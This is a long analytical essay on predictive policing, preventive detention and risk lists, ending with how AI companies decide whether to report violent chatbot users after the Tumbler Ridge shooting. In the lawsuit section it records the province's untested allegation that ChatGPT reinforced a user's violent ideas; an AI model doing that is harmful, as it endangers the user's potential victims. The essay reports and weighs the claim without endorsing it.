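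The test reverses when the response helps the person. If poverty caused by injustice raises someone's risk, that is a further reason to offer him support. Loi and colleagues therefore have a reason to prefer measures like Susser's, but only for some kinds of evidence.

One difficulty is that nobody can observe a society without the injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that people need only reasonable confidence about the mechanism, as with other judgements about what would have happened. Such confidence may be possible for a postcode, but it would be much harder to reach for a forecast that combined thousands of small clues, many of which no human had examined.

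The test also doesn't protect agency, and it isn't meant to. Loi and colleagues consider a tool that predicts reoffending from stress hormones and heart rate. This evidence could pass the test because the biology would be the same in a just society. They expect many people to find it less troubling than demographic profiling. But if Marek's watch recorded a racing pulse whenever he thought of his partner, officials who detained him because of it would still be acting on something he hadn't chosen. Loi and colleagues think respect for agency is compatible with prediction unless one holds a demanding view of free will.

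### Four standards for using force

Suppose officials set the threshold for detaining someone for a month at 0.50, close to the figure Slobogin suggests for confinement. They could use this threshold in four ways.

| Standard | Marek at 0.99, with nothing done | Marek at 0.90, armed and on his way |
|---|---|---|
| A number alone | Detain | Detain |
| A number plus conduct | Do not detain | Detain |
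| A number reached after a warning has failed | Detain only if a warning leaves him above 0.50 | Detain if an earlier warning failed |
| Prior consent | Detain only if he agreed to the rule | Detain only if he agreed to the rule |

**A probability threshold alone** would protect the partner in both situations and treat everyone with the same forecast alike. The strongest objection is that people would have no reliable way to stay free, which also supports Slobogin's conduct rule. Requiring a probability of 0.999 would mean detaining fewer people, but they would have no more control over whether they were detained.

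**A number plus conduct** solves that problem by requiring some step towards the harm. *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process* defends a stricter version, in which no public interest can justify preventive detention without significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour. Courts also sometimes require less other evidence when there is proof of conduct. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a defendant acquitted by reason of insanity to be committed on a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a criminal act proved beyond reasonable doubt "certainly indicates dangerousness". Jones had tried to steal a jacket, so even minor conduct may be enough if the law doesn't specify what kind counts.

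A legislature could deal with that by listing the steps that count. The more serious objection is that officials will sometimes wait for a step that comes too late for them to act on, and people will die as a result, thousands of them in the case of a pathogen.

One option is to **apply the threshold only after a warning has failed**. Officials would have to tell Marek the forecast, offer him help and then ask for a new forecast before they could detain him. Suppose, using invented figures, that they warn 1,000 people who each have a forecast of 0.30, and the forecaster then gives 100 of them 0.80 and the other 900 just 0.02. About 98 would still kill, down from 300, because the warning persuaded some people not to. It also helped the forecaster to tell the others apart. With a threshold of 0.50, officials could detain nobody before the warning, but now they can detain the 100. About 20 of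 those detained would be harmless, and about 18 future killers would remain among the 900.

This standard protects the chance to desist better than the first, and it can apply before Marek takes any step towards the killing. But a determined man who is warned also learns that officials are watching him. He may hide, find another weapon or strike that night, and somebody with a pathogen may release it within the hour. Officials could keep a guard in place while they deliver the warning, but a guard would protect only Marek's partner, not a whole city. They would also need to decide what counts as a failed warning. An innocent man who is told that a machine has predicted he will commit murder may shout at the messenger and call a lawyer, and neither is evidence that he will kill.

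**Prior consent** would allow force only under rules the person had accepted in advance. A man who knows he has a temper might agree while calm that a friend can take his gun if he ever threatens anyone. If the friend later takes it, the friend is carrying out the man's own decision, so the objection from agency is much weaker.

The possible victim's consent matters too. Purves borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Parry, in which a man is sawing through a lift cable to kill the passenger. A rescuer could shoot the attacker, but the passenger is committed to non-violence and refuses the rescue. Parry thinks the rescuer may not justify the shooting on the grounds that it would save the passenger. If there are five passengers and one accepts the rescue, saving that one is enough to justify it. When a rescue would also endanger innocent bystanders, the number of passengers who accept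 it becomes more important, since only the benefits to them count in its favour.

On this view, if Marek's partner refuses to have him detained, officials should leave the partner's life out of *H* and count only the danger to others, such as a neighbour who might be in the line of fire. The refusal must be valid, and Purves excludes refusals for trivial or morally objectionable reasons.

The strongest objection to prior consent is that the most dangerous people have the most reason to withhold it. A standard that requires everyone's agreement lets them veto their own restraint. If a majority agrees on everyone's behalf, people who voted against the rule haven't consented to it. If employers or landlords demand a signature, people who need work or a home may have no real choice. Officials also can't treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion, because people would then sign to avoid becoming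 suspects. Purves more modestly recommends that police departments explain their forecasting to the communities it affects, seek their agreement, and prefer measures that don't involve enforcement.

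## The record of preventive detention and police risk lists

Several governments already detain people or put them on lists because of what they might do. Courts have judged these programmes mainly by their written rules, but the results have depended at least as much on daily conditions in detention, how people get released, and how officers use the lists.

### Bail detention in the United States

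Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the head of New York's Genovese crime family and Vincent Cafaro as one of his captains. In 1986, a federal judge ordered both men jailed until trial. The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled that this kind of detention wasn't punishment, even though the people detained were presumed innocent. It considered what Congress had intended and whether the detention was excessive for preventing crime. The majority found that it wasn't excessive because the law allowing it applied only to serious charges, defendants got a prompt hearing and could have a lawyer, another law limited the wait for trial, and jails had to keep detainees apart from convicts where practicable. The majority declined to say how long detention could last before it became punishment.

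Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this test would permit almost anything. For example, if Congress found that unemployed people commit a lot of violent crime at night, it could put all of them under a dusk-to-dawn curfew and that would count as regulation too. He also noted that prosecutors had persuaded a judge that no conditions of release could make the public safe from Cafaro. A few months later, Cafaro began working undercover for the government, which agreed to his release on a $1 million bond.

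The majority called detention before trial "the carefully limited exception". Before the law took effect in 1984, federal courts held fewer than a quarter of defendants until trial. By 2019 they held about three-quarters, according to *Freedom Denied*, a 2022 report from the University of Chicago Law School. Detention was no longer a very limited exception, although immigration cases explain part of the rise and judges held some of these people because they might flee.

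### German detention after the sentence ends

German courts can order dangerous offenders into preventive detention once they have served their sentences. Until 1998, a first period of preventive detention could last no more than ten years. Parliament then removed the limit, even for people already detained. One of them, known as M., had been sentenced in 1986 to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, and had been in preventive detention since 1991.

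In *M. v. Germany* (2009), Germany argued that M.'s detention was preventive, so the rule against increasing a penalty after the crime did not apply. The European Court of Human Rights found that he was held in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, with small privileges such as wearing his own clothes, and got little help towards becoming safe to release. It concluded that the detention was a penalty, whatever German law called it, and that holding him beyond ten years violated his rights.

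Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 2011, ruling that the country's whole system of preventive detention was unconstitutional because it was too much like prison. The court gave parliament two years to replace it. Under the new system, authorities would have to offer intensive treatment, start it during the prison sentence so that detention might be unnecessary, house detainees apart from prisoners and in better conditions, and review each case at least once a year.

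The European Court considered the new system in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018). At 19, Ilnseher had killed a woman who was jogging. He served ten years, the longest sentence for someone his age, and a court then ordered his preventive detention under a law passed after the crime. From 2013 he lived in a new centre with larger rooms and far more therapy. The majority held that his detention there was lawful because he had a serious mental disorder and the centre was treating it, so the detention was no longer a penalty. Critics object that better conditions don't make it fair to add detention after the trial. Even so, the German reforms show that courts can make a state change how it treats the people it detains.

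Marek has no conviction and no disorder, so neither ruling would let Germany hold him this way. European human rights law does allow brief custody to prevent a specific offence. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court accepted that police could hold three football fans for several hours to stop a planned fight. The German state of Bavaria allows preventive detention for up to a month, and a judge can extend that to two. In 2022, judges there approved up to 30 days for climate activists who had blocked a road in Munich and said they would do it again. Because those activists had announced their intentions, Bavaria's practice does not clearly support detaining Marek on a forecast alone.

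### The Kansas programme for sex offenders

Kansas can confine a person charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence if a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder makes him likely to commit another. The state must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, prove it again every year, and release him once he is "safe to be at large". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this law by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). The majority reasoned that Kansas used past crimes only as evidence, that people who can't control themselves are unlikely to be deterred, and that those confined lived much like other psychiatric patients. Kansas also told the justices that the confined men were receiving about 31½ hours of treatment a week.

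The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Larned State Hospital* (2015) reports that the programme held 243 men in December 2014. Since it began in 1994, three men had completed it, courts had released 13 more for technical reasons, and 28 had died while in the programme.

The programme required zero to three hours of individual and group therapy a week, and at least eight hours of recreation and leisure classes. The 31½ hours may have included such classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Staff doing the yearly reviews didn't measure whether a man's mental condition still met the test for confinement, and the programme had no tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. About 40% of the men at the main hospital weren't taking part in treatment, although nobody could progress without it.

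In an earlier report, the auditors described the release standard as reducing the risk of another offence to "practically nil". If that means a risk below 1%, officials would have to release 299 men who had finished the programme and see none reoffend to be 95% confident that such men meet the standard. At three releases every twenty years, that would take about two thousand years.

The Kansas attorney general's office reviewed about 270 offenders a year, and only about 13 entered the programme. But the number of residents rose from 136 in 2005 to 264 in 2016. In 2005, one of the auditors told the Lawrence Journal-World, "The front door's open, and the back door's closed" (*State predicts high demand for program*). The head of the responsible agency objected that the 2015 audit overlooked recent improvements (Koranda, 2015, *Audit critical of Kansas sexual predator treatment program*). In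 2016, after the audit and a lawsuit, officials promised more personal treatment and more supervised visits to the community (Associated Press, 2016).

### England's indeterminate sentences

From 2005, judges in England and Wales could impose imprisonment for public protection, or IPP, on someone who had committed a serious violent or sexual offence and posed a "significant risk" of serious harm. The offender served a minimum term as punishment and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from them. At first, judges generally had to assume that an offender with an earlier conviction for a listed offence was dangerous. Ministers had expected about 900 additional prisoners, but courts imposed more than 8,700 IPP sentences.

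Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for new cases. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), the number of people serving it who had never been released fell from 4,614 in June 2015 to 856 in June 2026 and 832 that September. The June 2026 figure is about 1% of all prisoners, based on the total in the ministry's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). Since 2020 the number has fallen by 12–14% each year. If that continues, about 100 people will still be waiting for a first release in 2041.

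Release is hard to earn partly because the burden shifts after sentencing. A judge needed grounds to think an offender was dangerous, but the Parole Board needs grounds to think he is safe. To use invented figures, a judge might impose the sentence at a 30% risk of serious harm, while the board might release a prisoner only below 5%. A prisoner whose risk is now 15% would then stay in prison, even though a judge wouldn't impose the sentence at that level of risk.

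Prisons also made it hard for people to show that their risk had fallen. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of three men with minimum terms of two years or less. The Parole Board expected them to complete courses to reduce their risk, but they waited for places long after those terms had ended. The court found that their detention while they waited was arbitrary. Parliament's Justice Committee later concluded that the sentence damaged prisoners' mental health. A prisoner who despairs may break rules or harm himself, and officials may then read his behaviour as a sign of danger.

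People who are released can be sent back to prison. The Ministry of Justice's *Prison population* page leaves recalled prisoners out of its count, and in 2025 they outnumbered the prisoners who had never been released. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners* (2026), the minister Jake Richards said that probation officers recall someone when his risk may have become too great to manage in the community and he is behaving much as he did at the time of his original offence. He can be recalled without committing a new crime. A law passed in 2024 shortened the supervision period, so people now have a more realistic chance of completing it.

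### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Being put on a police list seems much milder than being detained. In a 2013 pilot, Chicago police listed 426 people as being at high risk of involvement in gun violence, largely because arrest records linked them to people who had been killed. District commanders were supposed to arrange preventive measures.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, and the city's homicides with their earlier trend. The list had no detectable effect on homicides or on anyone's chance of being shot. But people on the list were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that officers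 used them to look for suspects after shootings.

Of the 405 people killed in the city during the study, three were on the list, so it missed more than 99% of the victims. But people on the list were killed at about 47 times the rate of the average resident, so it did identify people in unusual danger.

The department replied that RAND had tested only the first version, and in 2016 it said that more than 70% of the people shot that year were on its list. But by 2017 the police had scores for nearly 400,000 people, about one resident in seven, and a longer list will include more victims. *Chicago* magazine calculated that more than half of the city's Black men in their twenties had a score. The police dropped the programme in 2019. Chicago's inspector general reported soon afterwards that the scores were unreliable, that officers lacked proper training, and that arrests could raise a person's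 score even without a conviction.

### Pasco County's home visits

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used criminal histories and other police records to choose "prolific offenders" whom it thought likely to break the law again. Deputies then visited them at home, often without suspecting them of any particular crime. The *Tampa Bay Times* found in 2020 that nearly 1,000 people had been targets over five years, including at least 100 children. Deputies had checked on them and their associates more than 12,500 times since 2015. They went to one 15-year-old's home or his mother's workplace 21 times in about five months.

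Some families received fines for overgrown grass or missing house numbers. A former deputy said his orders were to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued. The office kept a separate list of schoolchildren it considered at risk of becoming criminals, based partly on their grades, attendance and experience of abuse. It described that list as a way to offer mentoring, but many parents didn't know the list existed.

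The sheriff's office credited its approach with a large fall in burglary and theft. The newspaper found a similar fall in nearby areas, while violent crime rose in Pasco and fell around it. Four residents sued, and in a December 2024 settlement the office admitted violating their constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and promised not to restart the programme. A visit from a deputy might be a reasonable response to Marek's forecast, but by the twentieth visit in Pasco, the visits had become a punishment for being on the list.

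### British and American forecasting in 2026

Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, built at least 23 models to predict who would commit burglary, miss court, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. Wilding and Burgess investigated the models in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (Liberty Investigates and WIRED, June 2026). They obtained more than 36,000 performance scores and passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. For over three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend. The force says that it never used this model and that an automated process kept scoring it.

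Two other models rated children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation, using data such as school absence, mental health and rent arrears. The former head of the project says social workers already knew of most of the children with high scores. The police later tried to cover a larger area and stopped using Bristol council's data. One council worker then noticed that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Bristol had stopped using both models by June 2023. Independent reviewers who wanted to test them couldn't find the code or a list of the variables, so nobody can now establish which children they affected or how. The reviewers found that the shared database behind the models helped child protection staff and could lead to faster responses.

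The force still rates likely offenders. According to its most recent audit data, the model flags one in three people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags don't offend. So if 900 people go on to offend, it flags 300 of them, along with 100 people who don't. Its positive predictive value of 75% is far better than the burglary model's, though police may detect more offences by people they are already watching, which would raise the figure.

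To check for bias, the force compared average scores for white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. But two groups can have the same average score even if nearly all the people wrongly flagged belong to one of them. Eticas called the lack of more detailed testing a significant omission. The force's ethics group for data projects had never met, because officials hadn't identified a model that raised ethical issues.

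John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, was convicted of assault after a protest in 2017. It took him months and a team of solicitors to learn that he was in the police force's app for managing offenders. He later learned that he had no risk score because nothing had linked him to an offence in two years, but police kept his profile.

Other British forces use similar tools. West Yorkshire's scores individuals on how likely they are to reoffend, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) counts 70 AI tools in criminal justice in England and Wales, though most are unrelated to predicting crime. Sir Andy Marsh, who ran Avon and Somerset Police and now heads the College of Policing, wants to use prediction to find the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls.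 In Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*, he says such men often move from one victim to the next and are difficult to convict. That is a strong reason to investigate them, but it also creates a risk that police will use forecasts as a substitute for proving past crimes.

Testing can stop a bad tool before it does harm. Police once tried to use a tool to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. Futurism reported that it scored in the high 70s in early tests but later proved right less than 20% of the time, and forces abandoned it.

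US Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams study Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, according to 404 Media reporting that appears on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. In Montana, officers stopped a driver named Kyle Olson, supposedly over an obstructed number plate, and charged him with drink-driving. He found out about the financial analysis only because prosecutors had to disclose a document in his case. The agency defends the practice as a sensible way to find criminals. These teams seem to be looking for crimes already under way, so their forecasts differ from Marek's, but a driver who never learns the real reason for a stop cannot challenge that reason.

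### What Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The Act's introduction gives examples of such characteristics, including nationality, address, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

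The ban doesn't cover AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police in the EU couldn't use a system that gave Marek a probability of 0.30 because of his age, debts and address. If he had sent messages trying to hire a killer, they could use AI to help assess them. A lawsuit and a lawfully bought gun are harder to classify, since neither is a crime or clearly linked to one.

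The ban's reach depends largely on how the word "solely" is interpreted. A company could add an old arrest to a profile and claim that its system no longer relies solely on profiling. A critic would reply that an old arrest isn't directly linked to the predicted crime. The Act classes systems that escape the ban as high-risk and permits them subject to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The ban mostly doesn't cover forecasts about places, nor does it cover police officers who act on the same prejudices without using AI. The Act therefore introduces something like a conduct requirement for crime prediction, but only for some uses of AI.

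### Signs that a programme is going wrong

The same faults appear in very different programmes. An outsider can check for them without knowing how accurate the forecasts are.

| Fault | What to check |
|---|---|
| Prevention that resembles punishment | Whether daily life differs from prison, and whether people receive the treatment they need for release |
| A release test nobody can pass | How many people pass it each year, and how many die waiting |
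| A list that keeps growing | How many names officials remove each year, and why |
| Help that becomes surveillance | Who makes the visits, and what happens to people who decline them |
| Unequal burdens | How often each group is wrongly flagged or detained |

More accurate forecasts would not fix any of these faults. Even if every prediction had been right, Pasco's deputies could still have fined the same families for long grass.

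### The case for keeping these powers

Defenders of preventive detention can cite the case of Leroy Hendricks. In 1965 a state hospital discharged him as safe to be at large. He soon assaulted two more children, and after a later release he abused his stepchildren for about four years. He told the Kansas jury that the only sure way he could stop abusing children was to die. A stricter release test in 1965 would have protected several children.

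Cheryl Milloy followed 135 sex offenders in Washington State whom officials considered dangerous and had recommended for commitment, but prosecutors declined to seek it. Within six years, courts had convicted 23% of them, or about 31 men, of another serious sex offence. Detaining all 135 for those six years would have meant about 26 years of custody for each man it stopped. The true rate of offending was probably higher, because many victims never report sexual assaults. Prosecutors may also have sought to commit the most dangerous men, who would then be missing from this group. These results are much worse than those for the Baxstrom patients, who were older and mostly under supervision.

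England's indeterminate sentence gave the authorities time to correct a serious mistake about John Worboys, a London taxi driver convicted of drugging and attacking women. The Parole Board approved his release after about ten years, but two of his victims challenged the decision in court. Judges overturned it in 2018 because the board had not properly examined evidence of other attacks. Worboys later admitted attacking four more women and received a life sentence. He might already have been free under a fixed sentence.

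Allen and Laudan's argument about bail relies on the crimes people commit while awaiting trial. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) estimated the effect of detention on crime both before and after trial by comparing defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases happened to go to strict or lenient judges. Detention prevented some crime before trial but increased later crime by about as much. It also made defendants less likely to find regular work. These results are averages for ordinary defendants, so they don't show that detaining the few most dangerous people is pointless.

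The best evidence for risk lists comes from a programme that offered help without sending the police. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2023) describes a randomised trial of READI, which offered 18 months of paid work and therapy to men in Chicago at high risk of gun violence. An algorithm chose some of the 2,456 men in the trial, and outreach workers and prison staff chose the others. Overall, the offer produced no clear change in the study's main measure of serious violence. But among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%. The fall was greatest among those the algorithm also rated as high-risk, perhaps because the algorithm could identify danger while the outreach workers knew who was ready to accept help.

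## How AI companies decide whether to report a user who may be violent

Police forecasts rely mostly on records of what people have already done. A company that runs a chatbot may hold more revealing evidence, because some users describe the violence they are thinking about. Its staff then have to decide whether to tell the police about a user, usually without a law that sets out when they must.

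### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, automated systems at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged a user in British Columbia who had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Staff disagreed about whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user because it judged that the risk was not "credible and imminent". The user got round the ban by opening a second account.

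On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. Later that month, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The company said it had since revised its rules and would now report such an account, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

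In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. They want the company to cover costs including the emergency response, health care and a new school. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counts 37 earlier Tumbler Ridge cases in the same court and stresses that no court has tested any of the province's claims. Much of what people repeat about the case comes from these claims, so it helps to separate them from what OpenAI has admitted.

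| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI admits it |
| The user opened a second account after the ban | OpenAI disclosed it in February 2026 |
| Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the police | The province alleges it |
| OpenAI's leaders overruled the reviewers | The province alleges it |
| ChatGPT reinforced the user's violent ideas | The province alleges it |
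| One telephone call could have prevented the shooting | The province alleges it |

The province made these claims without having read the chats. OpenAI gave the chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting but refused to show them to provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province plans to amend its complaint once it obtains them. OpenAI has not yet responded to the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge suits and says they should be heard in British Columbia.

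### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes a procedure with four stages:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
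4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria or a probability of violence at which it reports a user to the police. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI mentions no way for them to find out about a police report or contest it.

The revised criteria account for users who never state a target, a means or a time. Suppose Marek tells a chatbot that his partner has ruined him, asks a week later how far a shotgun is accurate, and then asks how long people serve for murder. He has not announced a plan, so a reviewer who needed all three details would have to close the case. Under that requirement, someone carefully planning violence could also avoid a report by leaving out one detail.

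But these details also help reviewers tell someone who is planning violence from someone who is fantasizing, writing fiction or briefly upset. Without them, reviewers must rely more on tone and on patterns across conversations, so after the change they will probably flag more people who are dangerous, but also more who are harmless.

It also makes the word "imminent" hard to interpret. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, whereas in self-defence law an imminent threat is usually minutes away. If the revised rules would have led to a report in June 2025, "imminent" must mean something like "she could act at any time". That is true of a great many angry people, so the company would have to decide which of them to report mainly by judging whether the threat is "credible".

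### Two hundred referrals and no denominator

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

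Without the outcomes of these reports, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the share of reported users who were dangerous. Police might have confirmed a serious threat in five cases or in 150. A count of arrests would not be enough to tell, because an arrest shows only that officers took a threat seriously. It would be more useful to know how often police found preparations that the user had not mentioned in the chats, such as a hidden weapon or a map of the target's route.

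OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples. One concerned a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral cannot be one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July onwards.

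Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a referral with a clearer result. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. Because he had named a victim and a deadline, his case is weak evidence of how well the broader criteria work.

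Counting the dangerous people OpenAI missed would require starting with known attacks. In November 2026, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in Southport reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had used AI tools, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. OpenAI could publish how many of the attackers who used ChatGPT its systems had flagged beforehand and what its reviewers decided.

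OpenAI could also study users it banned for violence under the old rules but did not report to the police. Their later conduct would give a better idea of what happens without police intervention, although the ban itself may have affected it. Independent researchers could match a sample of these accounts to court records and publish only the totals. This would intrude on the privacy of people who mostly did nothing, but much less than a police visit would.

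OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for referrals about violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. It has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

### Anthropic's two known referrals

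Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published no threshold for reporting a user to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which the company reported a user.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user claimed he had bought an AR-15 rifle and said his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him and reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him.

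About six weeks later, a Florida woman told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and a weapon, so reporting them would probably have met even a strict test. Readers can learn less from these cases about how Anthropic handles vaguer threats. Brinsa objects that outsiders cannot find out who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that fall just short of it. He does not argue that the company should have kept quiet. In San Francisco, more than three days passed between the threat and the call, which is a long time if the company thought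 an attack was imminent. Anthropic was also protecting its own staff in that case, and most employers would call the police about a threat to shoot their chief executive, however they had learned of it.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

British Columbia's first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The woman was Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

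A person normally has no legal duty to control another person's behaviour or to warn anyone that person threatens. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist owes the intended victim a duty to take reasonable care to protect them. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened, before his release, to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood.

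No court has applied this duty to an AI company. OpenAI could argue that it is not a therapist, has never examined its users and has no professional standard for judging them. It could add that no one has shown that the Tumbler Ridge user identified a victim. The province is also seeking to recover its own costs, another difference from *Tarasoff*, where the victim's parents sued.

The province's best argument is that OpenAI did more than host the conversation. If trained reviewers read the chats, found a credible risk and recommended a referral, the company had already made the judgement that a therapist makes. The California court answered the objection that violence is hard to predict in a similar way, noting that Poddar's therapists had predicted it. A special relationship might then arise from what the company knew and its power to end the user's access. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia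 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that OpenAI held the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require OpenAI to do so.

A duty to warn based on what a company knows could discourage companies from reviewing violent chats. OpenAI would be liable because it had reviewed them, while a rival that never did would have nothing to warn anyone about. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. Liability on that claim could discourage other companies from making such promises. Judges or legislators could remove the incentive not to review chats by requiring every company to do it, but private companies would then have to monitor everyone's conversations.

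Justice William Clark dissented in *Tarasoff* because he thought a duty to warn would deter people from seeking treatment, make patients less candid, and lead therapists to have more of them confined. A company that faces 38 lawsuits over one user it did not report, and few over harmless users it reported, has a similar reason to report too many users.

### The decision as it looked in June 2025

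Readers now know whose account it was, but the reviewers saw it as one of many whose owners wrote about guns and killing. Judging their decision fairly requires knowing how many of those users went on to hurt someone, a number OpenAI has not published.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 accounts a year look as worrying as this one did, and that five of their users will each kill two people. If OpenAI reported all 10,000 and police visits stopped one of the five killers, the visits would save two lives, or one for every 5,000 visits. Many people would accept 5,000 quiet conversations on the doorstep to save one life. But if officers arrived armed and shot and killed one person in every 5,000 visits, they would kill as many people as they saved.

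A company that reports a user cannot control how the police respond, and a person who may need care can first face a frightening armed arrest. In April 2026, an armed French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reports that the FBI had detected the exchange and alerted the French authorities, though it is unclear whether OpenAI was involved. Police found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case. The man, who had a psychiatric history, was then committed to hospital against his will.

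Even a well-founded report may achieve nothing. In *The Southport Inquiry* (Home Office, 2026), the British Home Secretary told Parliament that before the murders, police had responded to five calls to the attacker's home, and he had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme. Officials considered each referral separately and passed responsibility for the risk to one another. In *Tarasoff* too, the police had met the killer and let him go. One call could plausibly have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but nobody can know that it would have.

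Whether OpenAI made a mistake in June 2025 depends largely on chats that the public has not seen. If they read like fiction or idle talk, a ban without a report was defensible, despite what followed. If the reviewers found a credible risk, OpenAI should have called the police, even based only on what it knew then. Without an imminent attack, there was good reason not to send an armed unit, but OpenAI should still have asked local officers to find out whether the user could get a gun. The ban was a weak substitute for a call because it left the user free, and she moved her conversations to an account that OpenAI had not connected with her.

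### Whether companies should report more

People who want a lower threshold can point out that a company often has only part of the evidence. Police may know that the same person has a violent record, or that a school rang them last week. A chat that seems inconclusive to OpenAI's reviewers could be decisive when combined with those facts. The Southport attacker went unstopped partly because nobody combined the evidence about him. A report also rests on something the user chose to write, unlike a forecast based on age or postcode.

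This argument holds only if the police have time to check the reports they receive. Alexander Rawle of YouTube told the Southport Inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the site removes would be impractical, though the inquiry's barrister was sceptical, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Hateful comments are far more common than threats in private chats, and YouTube has an interest in not reporting them. Still, a police force that receives fifty weak reports a day will probably read a serious one less carefully.

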